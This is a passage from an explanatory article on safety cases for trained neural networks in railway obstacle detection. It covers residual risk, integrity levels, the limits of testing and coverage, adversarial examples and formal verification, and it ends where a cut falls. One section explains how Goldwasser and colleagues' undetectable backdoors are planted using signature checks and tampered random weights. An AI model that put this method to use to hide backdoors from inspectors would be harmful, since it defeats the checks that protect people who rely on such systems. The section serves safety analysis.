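# Incomplete analysis of trained neural networks and the residual risk of safety-critical systems

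## Safety cases, residual risk and trained networks

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signals and aircraft flight controls. In many industries, the developer must present a safety case before such a system enters service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers now want to build some of these systems around neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A network that processes camera images has far more possible inputs than anyone could examine, so some of its dangerous behaviour may go undetected, and the safety case must account for the remaining risk.

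*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains. A trained network and conventional image-processing software both search camera images for obstacles on the track. The detector's tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which it may report a clear track when an obstacle is present, is once per ten million hours.

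### Hazards and how often they may occur

Safety engineers give several everyday words fixed meanings. In the November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for safety-related electronics in railway signalling, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An accident is an unintended event that results in harm, and a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. A false all-clear from the obstacle detector is a hazard, but it may not lead to an accident, since the obstacle could be an animal that wanders off in time. Risk combines the frequency of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a system that very rarely kills someone can still count as safe.

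CENELEC also distinguishes a fault, which is a state, from a failure, which is an event. A wrongly wired relay is a fault from the day the fitter installs it, but the failure occurs only when the signal should change and does not.

The more severe the accident a failure could cause, the rarer that failure has to be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets two numerical targets for technical systems in European railways. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, developers need not reduce the risk further once they have shown that the failure occurs at most once per billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is once per ten million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). "Directly" means that nothing else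 has to go wrong first. If a barrier outside the system could prevent the accident, the developer may argue for a less strict target.

Gleirscher and colleagues also use 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate for the freight detector, following earlier railway research, because a freight train hitting an obstacle would endanger fewer people than a passenger train would. At exactly that rate, one detector running day and night would produce a false all-clear about once every 1,140 years, and a thousand detectors would produce one roughly every fourteen months.

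Engineers sort such targets into safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four. A higher level requires stricter development methods and a lower failure rate.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (function in frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure per demand (function needed at most once a year) |
|---|---|---|
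| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The freight detector's target falls on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues call it SIL 3, while Jovicic (2017), in *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*, written for the EU's railway agency, pairs the same figure with SIL 2. The development methods differ between the two levels, although the permitted rate is the same.

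### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or disturbance. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, notes that the rate of such failures may still be predictable. An engineer who runs ten thousand relays for a thousand hours and counts five failures can estimate the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

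Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, the design or the software. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that "occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs" or under particular environmental or application conditions. Suppose a program miscalculates the braking distance whenever the track is perfectly level. Every copy makes the same mistake on every level stretch, so an engineer would learn no more from running ten thousand copies on the same inputs than from running one.

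Jovicic explains that railway developers demonstrate the numerical target only for random hardware failures. The railway standards treat systematic failures, such as design mistakes, as impossible to quantify, so developers control them through methods of specification, review and testing that become more demanding as the SIL rises. The hourly figure in a conventional railway safety case therefore excludes design mistakes.

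This arrangement works badly for a trained network. When the network misses an obstacle, the failure is systematic, because no part has worn out and the same image would produce the same miss on every train that carries the network. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that an assessor may neglect leftover design faults in hardware and ordinary software built to the strictest level, but they hold that the assessor has to count those in the trained network. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports them. Its panel concluded that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, partly because training favours common situations over rare ones, and that designers have to plan for the errors.

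### From a fixed fault to a probability

A fault that produces the same result every time can still be given a probability, because chance events outside the network determine whether an input that triggers it turns up.

A demand is one occasion on which the component has to do its job; for the detector, an obstacle comes within range. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in real use. Write Q(x) for the probability that the next demand presents input x, and D for the set of inputs on which the network gives a dangerous output. The failure probability per demand is then the total probability of that set:

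p = Σ Q(x), summed over all x in D.

Suppose a network misses only grey tarpaulins at dusk. If one obstacle in 5,000 on a certain line is a grey tarpaulin at dusk, p is 0.0002. If the proportion is one in 200 on a line through farmland, p is 0.005 there, twenty-five times as high for the same network. A failure probability is therefore close to meaningless without a stated profile. The National Academies describe the same effect in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on data from a university hospital and then install it in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

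Multiplying p by the number of demands per hour gives a failure rate that engineers can compare with a tolerable hazard rate.

### Residual risk as a chain of factors

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have applied all their safety measures, and it includes the risk from faults nobody has found. A convenient way to write it appears in Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, though the decomposition itself is older:

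expected loss per demand = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F].

F is the event that the component fails, H is the event that this failure leads to harm despite the other safeguards, and S is the severity of the harm in some measurable unit. The vertical bar means "given that". In an invented example, if the detector misses one obstacle in a thousand, one miss in ten ends in a harmful collision, and these collisions kill 0.5 people on average, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one death per 20,000 obstacles.

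The formula is true by the rules of probability, provided that the assessor measures each factor under the condition written into it, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a signaller who watches the line through trackside cameras might catch nine obstacles in ten on average. If the network's misses happen mostly in fog, that average is the wrong number to use, because the signaller cannot see in fog either. Srivastava therefore asks for separate evidence on each factor. The first needs failure data under a stated operating distribution, and the second needs tests of the safeguards in situations where the component has already failed.

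An undiscovered fault in the network affects the first factor. It can also make the estimate of the second unreliable, because nobody can deliberately test a safeguard against a kind of failure they don't know about.

Multiplying probability by severity assigns the same risk to a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, but many people would not consider them equal. Some harms have no sensible numerical scale, and Srivastava excludes them from the calculation. Harm can also occur when every component works as intended, for example through misuse, and that needs its own analysis.

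### What a safety case contains

The National Academies list the basic steps of a safety assessment as hazard analysis, risk assessment, safety requirements, design, verification and monitoring in service. The safety case collects the results into an argument that an outsider can check. CENELEC defines the safety case more narrowly, as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements.

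A small part of a safety case might claim that the train brakes if the detector loses power. The argument is that the brakes stay off only while they receive a live signal from the detector, and that the detector cannot send this signal without power. The evidence consists of the wiring diagrams, an independent engineer's review of them, and a record of fifty trials in which testers cut the power and the train braked each time. An assessor might object that a backup battery in the circuit could maintain the signal. The developer would then have to show from the diagrams that there is no such battery.

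To support the claim that the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in a thousand on a given line, the developer can offer a record of test images with the network's answer to each. The argument must extend from those images to all the obstacles the train will ever meet, and the assessor objects that the network may fail on some kind of image that nobody tried. A wiring diagram can settle the question about the battery, but no comparable document exists for the network because of how a network acquires its behaviour.

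### Code that people write and weights that they do not

Conventional safety software starts from written requirements, such as "apply the brakes if the train is more than 5 km/h over the limit and nobody has braked yet." A programmer turns this into a condition in the code, and the developers record the link between the two. Tracing these links in both directions shows whether any requirement lacks code or any code lacks a requirement. Reviewers then check the code against the requirement and may notice, for example, that the programmer compared a speed in miles per hour with a limit in kilometres per hour.

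Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. At its simplest the tests have to run every statement, or take every decision both ways. The strictest common form, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the brake rule:

- too fast and nobody has braked, so the program brakes;
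- too fast but someone has already braked, so it does nothing;
- within the limit and nobody has braked, so it does nothing.

These steps give each part of the program a known purpose and at least one relevant test. They do not prove the software correct, and coverage cannot reveal a requirement that everyone forgot.

A neural network has code too, but the code is short and general. The first layer of a simple network takes the pixel values x and computes max(0, Wx + b), where W and b are tables of numbers and the maximum replaces every negative result with zero. Each later layer does much the same to the previous layer's output. The numbers in the tables are called weights (strictly, weights and biases), and no programmer chooses them. Training begins with more or less arbitrary values, runs labelled images through the network, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The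 same code that detects obstacles on a railway could sort photographs of skin complaints if it had different weights.

Conventional methods are therefore of little use for checking a trained network. A requirement to detect a person lying across the rails can be traced to a folder of photographs, but no line of code implements it. A reviewer who opens the weights finds a very long list of numbers. High code coverage is easy to reach and shows little, because a single image runs nearly all the code whether the answer is right or wrong. Engineers can still verify by ordinary means that the software multiplies and adds correctly, and Gleirscher and colleagues treat that software separately from the trained network. But if the weights are bad, the network can miss an obstacle even when the arithmetic is correct.

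According to the National Academies, data take the place of a written specification for a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, developers assume smoothness, roughly that an input lying between two known ones should get a response lying between theirs. Training can also produce a rule nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Its developers had not written that rule anywhere, so there was no line stating it for a reviewer to find.

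### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even if an assessor knew that p was exactly 0.001, the outcome of the next demand would be uncertain, because nobody can predict which obstacle will turn up. This uncertainty is called aleatory and comes from the randomness of the world. An assessor who does not know whether p is 0.001 or 0.01 also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More testing or better analysis can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

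Incomplete analysis of a network adds epistemic uncertainty. With fixed weights and a given profile of use, the network has a definite p, but the assessor has not been able to determine it.

Two networks can have the same expected number of failures but very different chances of failing at all. Suppose one assessor knows that a network's probability of failure per demand, p, is 0.001. A second assessor, looking at another network, thinks there is a 90% chance that it has no dangerous fault and a 10% chance that it has a fault that makes p 0.01. Both expect one failure in a thousand independent demands. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, for the first network and only about 10% for the second. But if the second network has the fault, the operator should expect around ten failures. If every train in a fleet carries a copy of that network, either all of them have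 the fault or none do, so adding trains does not spread the risk.

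## Why testing cannot establish what a trained network will do

Running a network on many inputs and checking the answers finds many faults, but it cannot show that none remain.

### The number of possible inputs

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, so there are 256³⁰⁷² different images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. A computer testing a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶.

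Nearly all the images a network could receive are coloured noise that no camera would ever record. Excluding them still leaves too many to test, because obstacles, distances, light and weather can combine in so many ways, so any test set is only a sample. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) judged that collecting and simulating road images could cover at most a tiny fraction of the rare situations a self-driving car might meet.

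Most ordinary software can't be tested on every input either. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, yet engineers trust it after a handful of tests because they have a reason to expect it to behave the same way on untested inputs. They lack that reason for a trained network.

### Why one test does not stand for many

A program might brake a train when it is more than 5 km/h over the limit and nobody has braked yet. It runs exactly the same instructions for a train that is 20 km/h over the limit as for one that is 30 km/h over. If the program brakes correctly at 20, the tester has good grounds to expect the same at 30. A programmer could have written a formula that fails at exactly 27, but a reviewer would probably notice it in the code. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) states the assumption behind this practice,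 which is that within a group of similar inputs, either all trigger a failure or none do.

A network's code has hardly any separate paths that could be used to group inputs. Every image goes through the same multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code.

A tester could instead count each combination of active and inactive neurons as a path. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and in the simple network described earlier it is either active and passes on a positive number, or inactive and outputs zero. But a thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, reject modified condition/decision coverage for networks because the number of branches to examine can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and typical networks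 have millions of neurons.

Even a complete list of combinations of active and inactive neurons would not be enough, because the same combination can produce different answers. Suppose a toy network with one neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1) from a brightness x and reports an obstacle if the result is above 0.5. The neuron is active at both x = 0.6 and x = 0.9. At x = 0.6 the result is 0.2 and the network reports a clear track, while at x = 0.9 the result is 0.8 and it reports an obstacle.

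Ordinary tests can miss a fault, as Pei and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. Hardly any face in a normal test set has a red nose, so few tests, if any, activate both neurons strongly. The network might classify every red-nosed clown as a car, and the test results would still look good.

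### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the score for "obstacle" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small image, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. If an attacker changes each number by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 2/255, or about 1.2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

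If the original score was 0.5 above the threshold, the attacker's version produces a miss, while the network still classifies almost every randomly altered version correctly. A tester who adds random noise to an image and sees no failures has therefore learned very little about the worst change of that size. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many tiny changes can add up in them in much the same way. An attacker works out which way to change each pixel by calculating how the output responds to it.

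Pei and colleagues used this kind of calculation to search for failures in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons. On average, their program took at most a second on an ordinary laptop to produce an input that a network got wrong. One of the networks, which used Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, steered a car. It correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. A person can see the difference between the two images, but it could arise without an attacker, since a passing cloud would also darken the road.

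Adversarial examples show that a network which passes on one image can fail on another that looks the same. They do not show that it fails often. An image with 3,072 carefully chosen changes may have practically no chance of turning up on a railway, in which case it adds almost nothing to the failure probability per demand. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a tester who concentrates on such images may miss failures on ordinary and borderline ones.

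### Tests without a specification

Every test needs an expected answer. The tester takes it from the requirement for the brake rule, but for a network that detects pedestrians, somebody has to decide whether a person on a scooter, a child in a pram or a life-size figure on a billboard counts as a pedestrian. On a railway, somebody has to decide how large a fallen branch must be to count as an obstacle.

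The data serve as the specification, so these decisions exist only as labels on individual pictures. Rueß and Burton point out that engineers often choose machine learning because nobody can fully describe the operating environment. A more detailed requirement is therefore hard to write, and unforeseen cases will remain.

People can label the same image differently, which creates an error that no classifier can avoid. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) includes this error in its analysis. If seven labellers in ten call a certain kind of figure a cyclist and three call it a pedestrian, any fixed answer contradicts at least 30% of the labels. A tester who counts these contradictions as failures is partly measuring disagreement among the labellers.

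Testers can look for errors without knowing the right answer for each input. Pei and colleagues ran several networks with the same task on each input and looked for disagreements. If two driving networks steer in opposite directions, at least one must be wrong. This method cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Rueß and Burton suggest checking general properties, for example that a stretched or rotated picture of a cat is still classified as a cat.

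Another property, resilience, requires the output to stay the same when the input changes by less than a small distance ε. A network that gives the same wrong answer for an image and all its neighbours still satisfies this. A useful network cannot satisfy it everywhere, because a long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a blocked track into a picture of a clear one, and a network that never changed its answer along the way would give the same answer to both. Somebody still has to decide where the answer should change.

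### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the proportion of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. The single inputs that executed all the code reached less than 10% neuron coverage, so further tests could still increase it. *DeepGauge* (2018) introduced finer measures, and other researchers have added more.

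| Measure | What the test set has to do |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Raise each neuron's output above a threshold at least once |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k sections of every neuron's output range |
| Boundary coverage | Push neurons' outputs outside their expected range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
| Surprise coverage | Produce internal activity at various distances from that on the training data |

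The DeepXplore results do not establish whether test sets with higher coverage expose more faults, as hoped. The program found thousands of errors, but it searched for disagreement between networks while also raising coverage, so coverage may have contributed little to its success.

Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by modifying standard attack algorithms to favour images that activated more neurons. *D-Score* (2023) reports that, in their study, test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural images, and produced errors biased towards particular answers. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated a similar comparison by another group, adding a larger network and sharper images. It confirmed that generating tests to raise coverage is less effective than using the network's gradients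 to look for errors. However, retraining on the errors found through gradients did not repair those found through coverage, so the coverage methods were finding some different faults.

The evidence is mixed on whether coverage correlates with the number of natural errors, meaning ordinary images that the network gets wrong. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* cites several studies that found no significant correlation, although coverage did rise with adversarial examples. *NPC* (2022) describes an experiment in which plain neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage both rose as test sets included more misclassified images, but one form of surprise coverage did not change at all on the image classifier AlexNet.

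This experiment shows that known failures can raise coverage, but a tester needs higher coverage to reveal unknown failures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes it as an assumption of the method that higher coverage improves the chance of finding errors. The survey also lists the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

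Some measures also have mathematical defects. Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023 that had outperformed its rivals in its inventors' experiments. It scores a test set by how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in one neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though no test was removed. The inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order in which the tests run. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%.

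Coverage can still help a developer, for example by revealing that no test has activated a certain group of neurons. But none of these studies links a level of coverage to a failure probability, so an assessor told that a test set reached 95% coverage cannot conclude anything about how often the network will fail.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

When a test misses an accidental fault, a cleverer test might have found it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that someone can deliberately plant faults that no efficient test can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the network gives the answer the company wants.

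The proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The backdoor works as follows:

- The company treats most of each loan application as a message and reserves a few inconspicuous digits for a signature.
- It adds a signature check that runs alongside the original network. The check fails on ordinary applications, so the original answer stands.
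- To get a loan approved, the company signs the application and writes the signature into the reserved digits. The check then succeeds and overrides the answer.

To trigger the backdoor in a test, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. The proof also covers only efficient testers, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

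Under this assumption, the method works on any classifier, and no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and tampered networks give different answers. The bank's accuracy tests would therefore give the same results for both, as would any other efficient black-box test, meaning one that only runs the network and looks at its answers.

The theorem means that no efficient black-box test can guarantee, for every network it might receive, that the network has no dangerous inputs. It does not imply that accidental faults are equally well hidden. It also does not imply a higher failure probability in ordinary use, because a valid signature would almost never occur by chance. A dishonest programmer could put the same signature check into conventional software, but a reviewer could look for it in the source code.

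Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result for inspectors who can see the weights. It applies to certain networks with a single hidden layer, where the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and never changes them. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but contains a secret direction. Moving an input in that direction reverses the network's answer. The proof for one such type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for another type assumes the same of a problem about hidden patterns in random graphs. Under these assumptions, no efficient inspector can tell an honest network from a tampered one, even with all the weights and the training data.

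*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) later extended this result to pre-trained image classifiers of types in practical use, again under an assumption about computational difficulty. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that, for a restricted class of deep networks, even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guess.

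An attacker who can only tamper with the labels in the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if training on such data teaches the network which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender can run the same training and learn the same rule. The defender needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from detecting a backdoor.

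Some defences try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered averaging the network's answers over many noisy copies of each input. This works if the changes that trigger the backdoor are smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop it would eventually ruin the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

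*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which starts from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program does addition and subtraction modulo some large number, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. Each step has about a 15% chance of going wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to find out which inputs are bad.

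The method applies to machine learning only when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the presence of an obstacle in a photograph follows any of these forms. A railway can more practically protect against a planted fault by controlling who trains the network and how. It would also have to control the random numbers used in training, since the 2022 backdoors for inspected networks require tampering only with those numbers.

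### Statistical and analytic claims

Testing can still support a claim about how often a network fails. A tester can estimate p, the failure probability per demand, by drawing demands at random from the operational profile. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of tests and the number of failures among them, not on the number of possible inputs. A thousand randomly drawn obstacles are as informative about p when there are 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images as when there are a million.

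Zhao and colleagues make p the main reliability measure in their safety argument for networks, and they count every wrong answer as a failure.

An analytic claim is about every input in a stated set. With D again standing for the inputs on which the network gives a dangerous output, Q for the operational profile, and R for the set of inputs under consideration, the two claims are:

- **Statistical:** the total of Q(x) over all x in D is at most p₀, with a stated level of confidence.
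- **Analytic:** no input in R belongs to D.

Formal verification aims to prove analytic claims, which a single dangerous input in R refutes, however rarely that input occurs. The statistical claim can be true even if R contains dangerous inputs, as long as their total probability is small enough, and it does not identify them.

The claim that the network detects every tarpaulin is false on both lines, because it misses grey ones at dusk. The claim that p is at most 0.001 is true on the line where p is 0.0002, but false on the farmland line, where p is 0.005.

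A statistical claim therefore depends on how well the tests match real use. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that in driving, a change of weather or camera setup can be enough to spoil the match. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual calculations assume independent demands and a constant profile, and they list justifying both assumptions as an open challenge. The claim also offers no protection against an attacker, who would choose inputs from D deliberately.

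The tests that are best at finding faults are often unsuitable for estimating p. A program like DeepXplore deliberately seeks out failures, so the proportion of its inputs that fail is not directly related to the proportion of failures in service. If the search finds nothing, the tester can make neither an analytic claim, because the program did not examine every input, nor a statistical one, because it did not draw its inputs from the operational profile. Rueß and Burton similarly point out that an unsuccessful search for adversarial examples usually provides no stated level of confidence that none exist.

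## What formal verification and inspection of a network leave open

A verifier is a program that tries to prove an analytic claim by calculating with whole ranges of inputs at once, so it can cover more inputs than any test set. The developer chooses the region of inputs and the property the output must have there.

### A small proof

Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

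ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z). Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each number instead of its value. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. Each neuron's output then lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but the upper bound of 2, though correct, is too loose to prove it. The calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which cannot happen because one outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1.

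Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron produces 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron produces 0 and the second at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, which completes the proof.

A method that stops after the first calculation is incomplete. It may prove a property, but it may also return "unknown" when the property is true. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input in the region that violates it. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1.5, x = 0.9 would be a counterexample.

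Passing ranges from layer to layer in this way is the simplest form of bound propagation. Better forms use sloping lines as bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without a split. The x terms cancel because the lines preserve the connection between the two neurons and their shared input. In a deep network, though, the gaps between the lines and the true function can build up over the layers until the bound is again too loose.

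### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine such bounds with splitting, a procedure known as branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, the proof for this region is complete.
3. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, and stop if the search finds one.
4. If it finds none, split the region in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

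The verifier can split the range of an input, as in the small proof, or split on a neuron, treating it as active in one case and inactive in the other. It needs to split only on undecided neurons, whose bounds allow both states. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network's calculation and the property reduce to linear inequalities, which a computer can solve efficiently.

With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. The small network has two undecided neurons, so four combinations, but only two matter because x cannot be both above and below zero. Ten undecided neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) notes that splitting generally takes exponential time, so current tools use advanced strategies to choose splits. A good split on one neuron often fixes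 the state of many others, and a good bound can settle millions of combinations at once.

### Why some networks will always be hard

Probably no verification method avoids exponential growth on every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues stated that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in their proof and repaired them. The problem is to decide whether any input in one set leads to an output in another, where linear inequalities describe both sets. For a safety property, the second set contains the dangerous outputs.

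NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. Here the proposal is a list of which neurons are active, and the computer checks it by solving the linear inequalities. NP-complete problems are also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. To show that the network problem is this hard, Sälzer and Lange translate a logic problem, 3SAT, into a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and small groups of neurons compute "not", "or" and "and".

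The translation from 3SAT has to exclude inputs such as 0.3, which stand for neither true nor false. The neurons meant to do this in the 2017 proof accepted every value between 0 and 1. The repaired version computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it impossible.

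The problem stays hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is hard in the same sense even to prove that the one output of a network with one hidden layer never exceeds a threshold. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks only four neurons wide.

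All these theorems concern the worst case, so they do not imply that the network on a particular train is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. Within a small input region, most neurons of a large network may be always active or always inactive, so the verifier has to split into cases on only the few that remain.

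### What current verifiers can do

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs verifiers on a common set of problems every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances and 467 networks, which ranged in size from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million.

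The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then incomplete bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551.

The winner's results varied a great deal from task to task:

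| Task | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

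A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The largest network was easy to verify, though some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but use a more complicated kind of layer, and 77 of their instances remained unsolved. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, which in principle allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, yet three tools solved every instance within a time limit of about two minutes.

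The 94% also depends on which instances were chosen. Nearly a third of them are the small sentence classifiers. For the vision transformers, the designers removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. A railway developer therefore cannot treat 94% as the chance that verification will succeed on an obstacle detector.

Verifiers are software and have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, a new and unfinished tool, had 955 such errors, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and the winner had one. The published totals combine invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, with false proofs, which could put a dangerous network into service.

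The totals may also count false proofs, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances and received full marks, although the winner could prove only 123. ACT may have been right, but it answered seven instances incorrectly in a different set of 72, and the designers had already removed the transformer instances most likely to expose a mistake. It would be safer to require each verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program could check it, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition.

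### Proofs around test images

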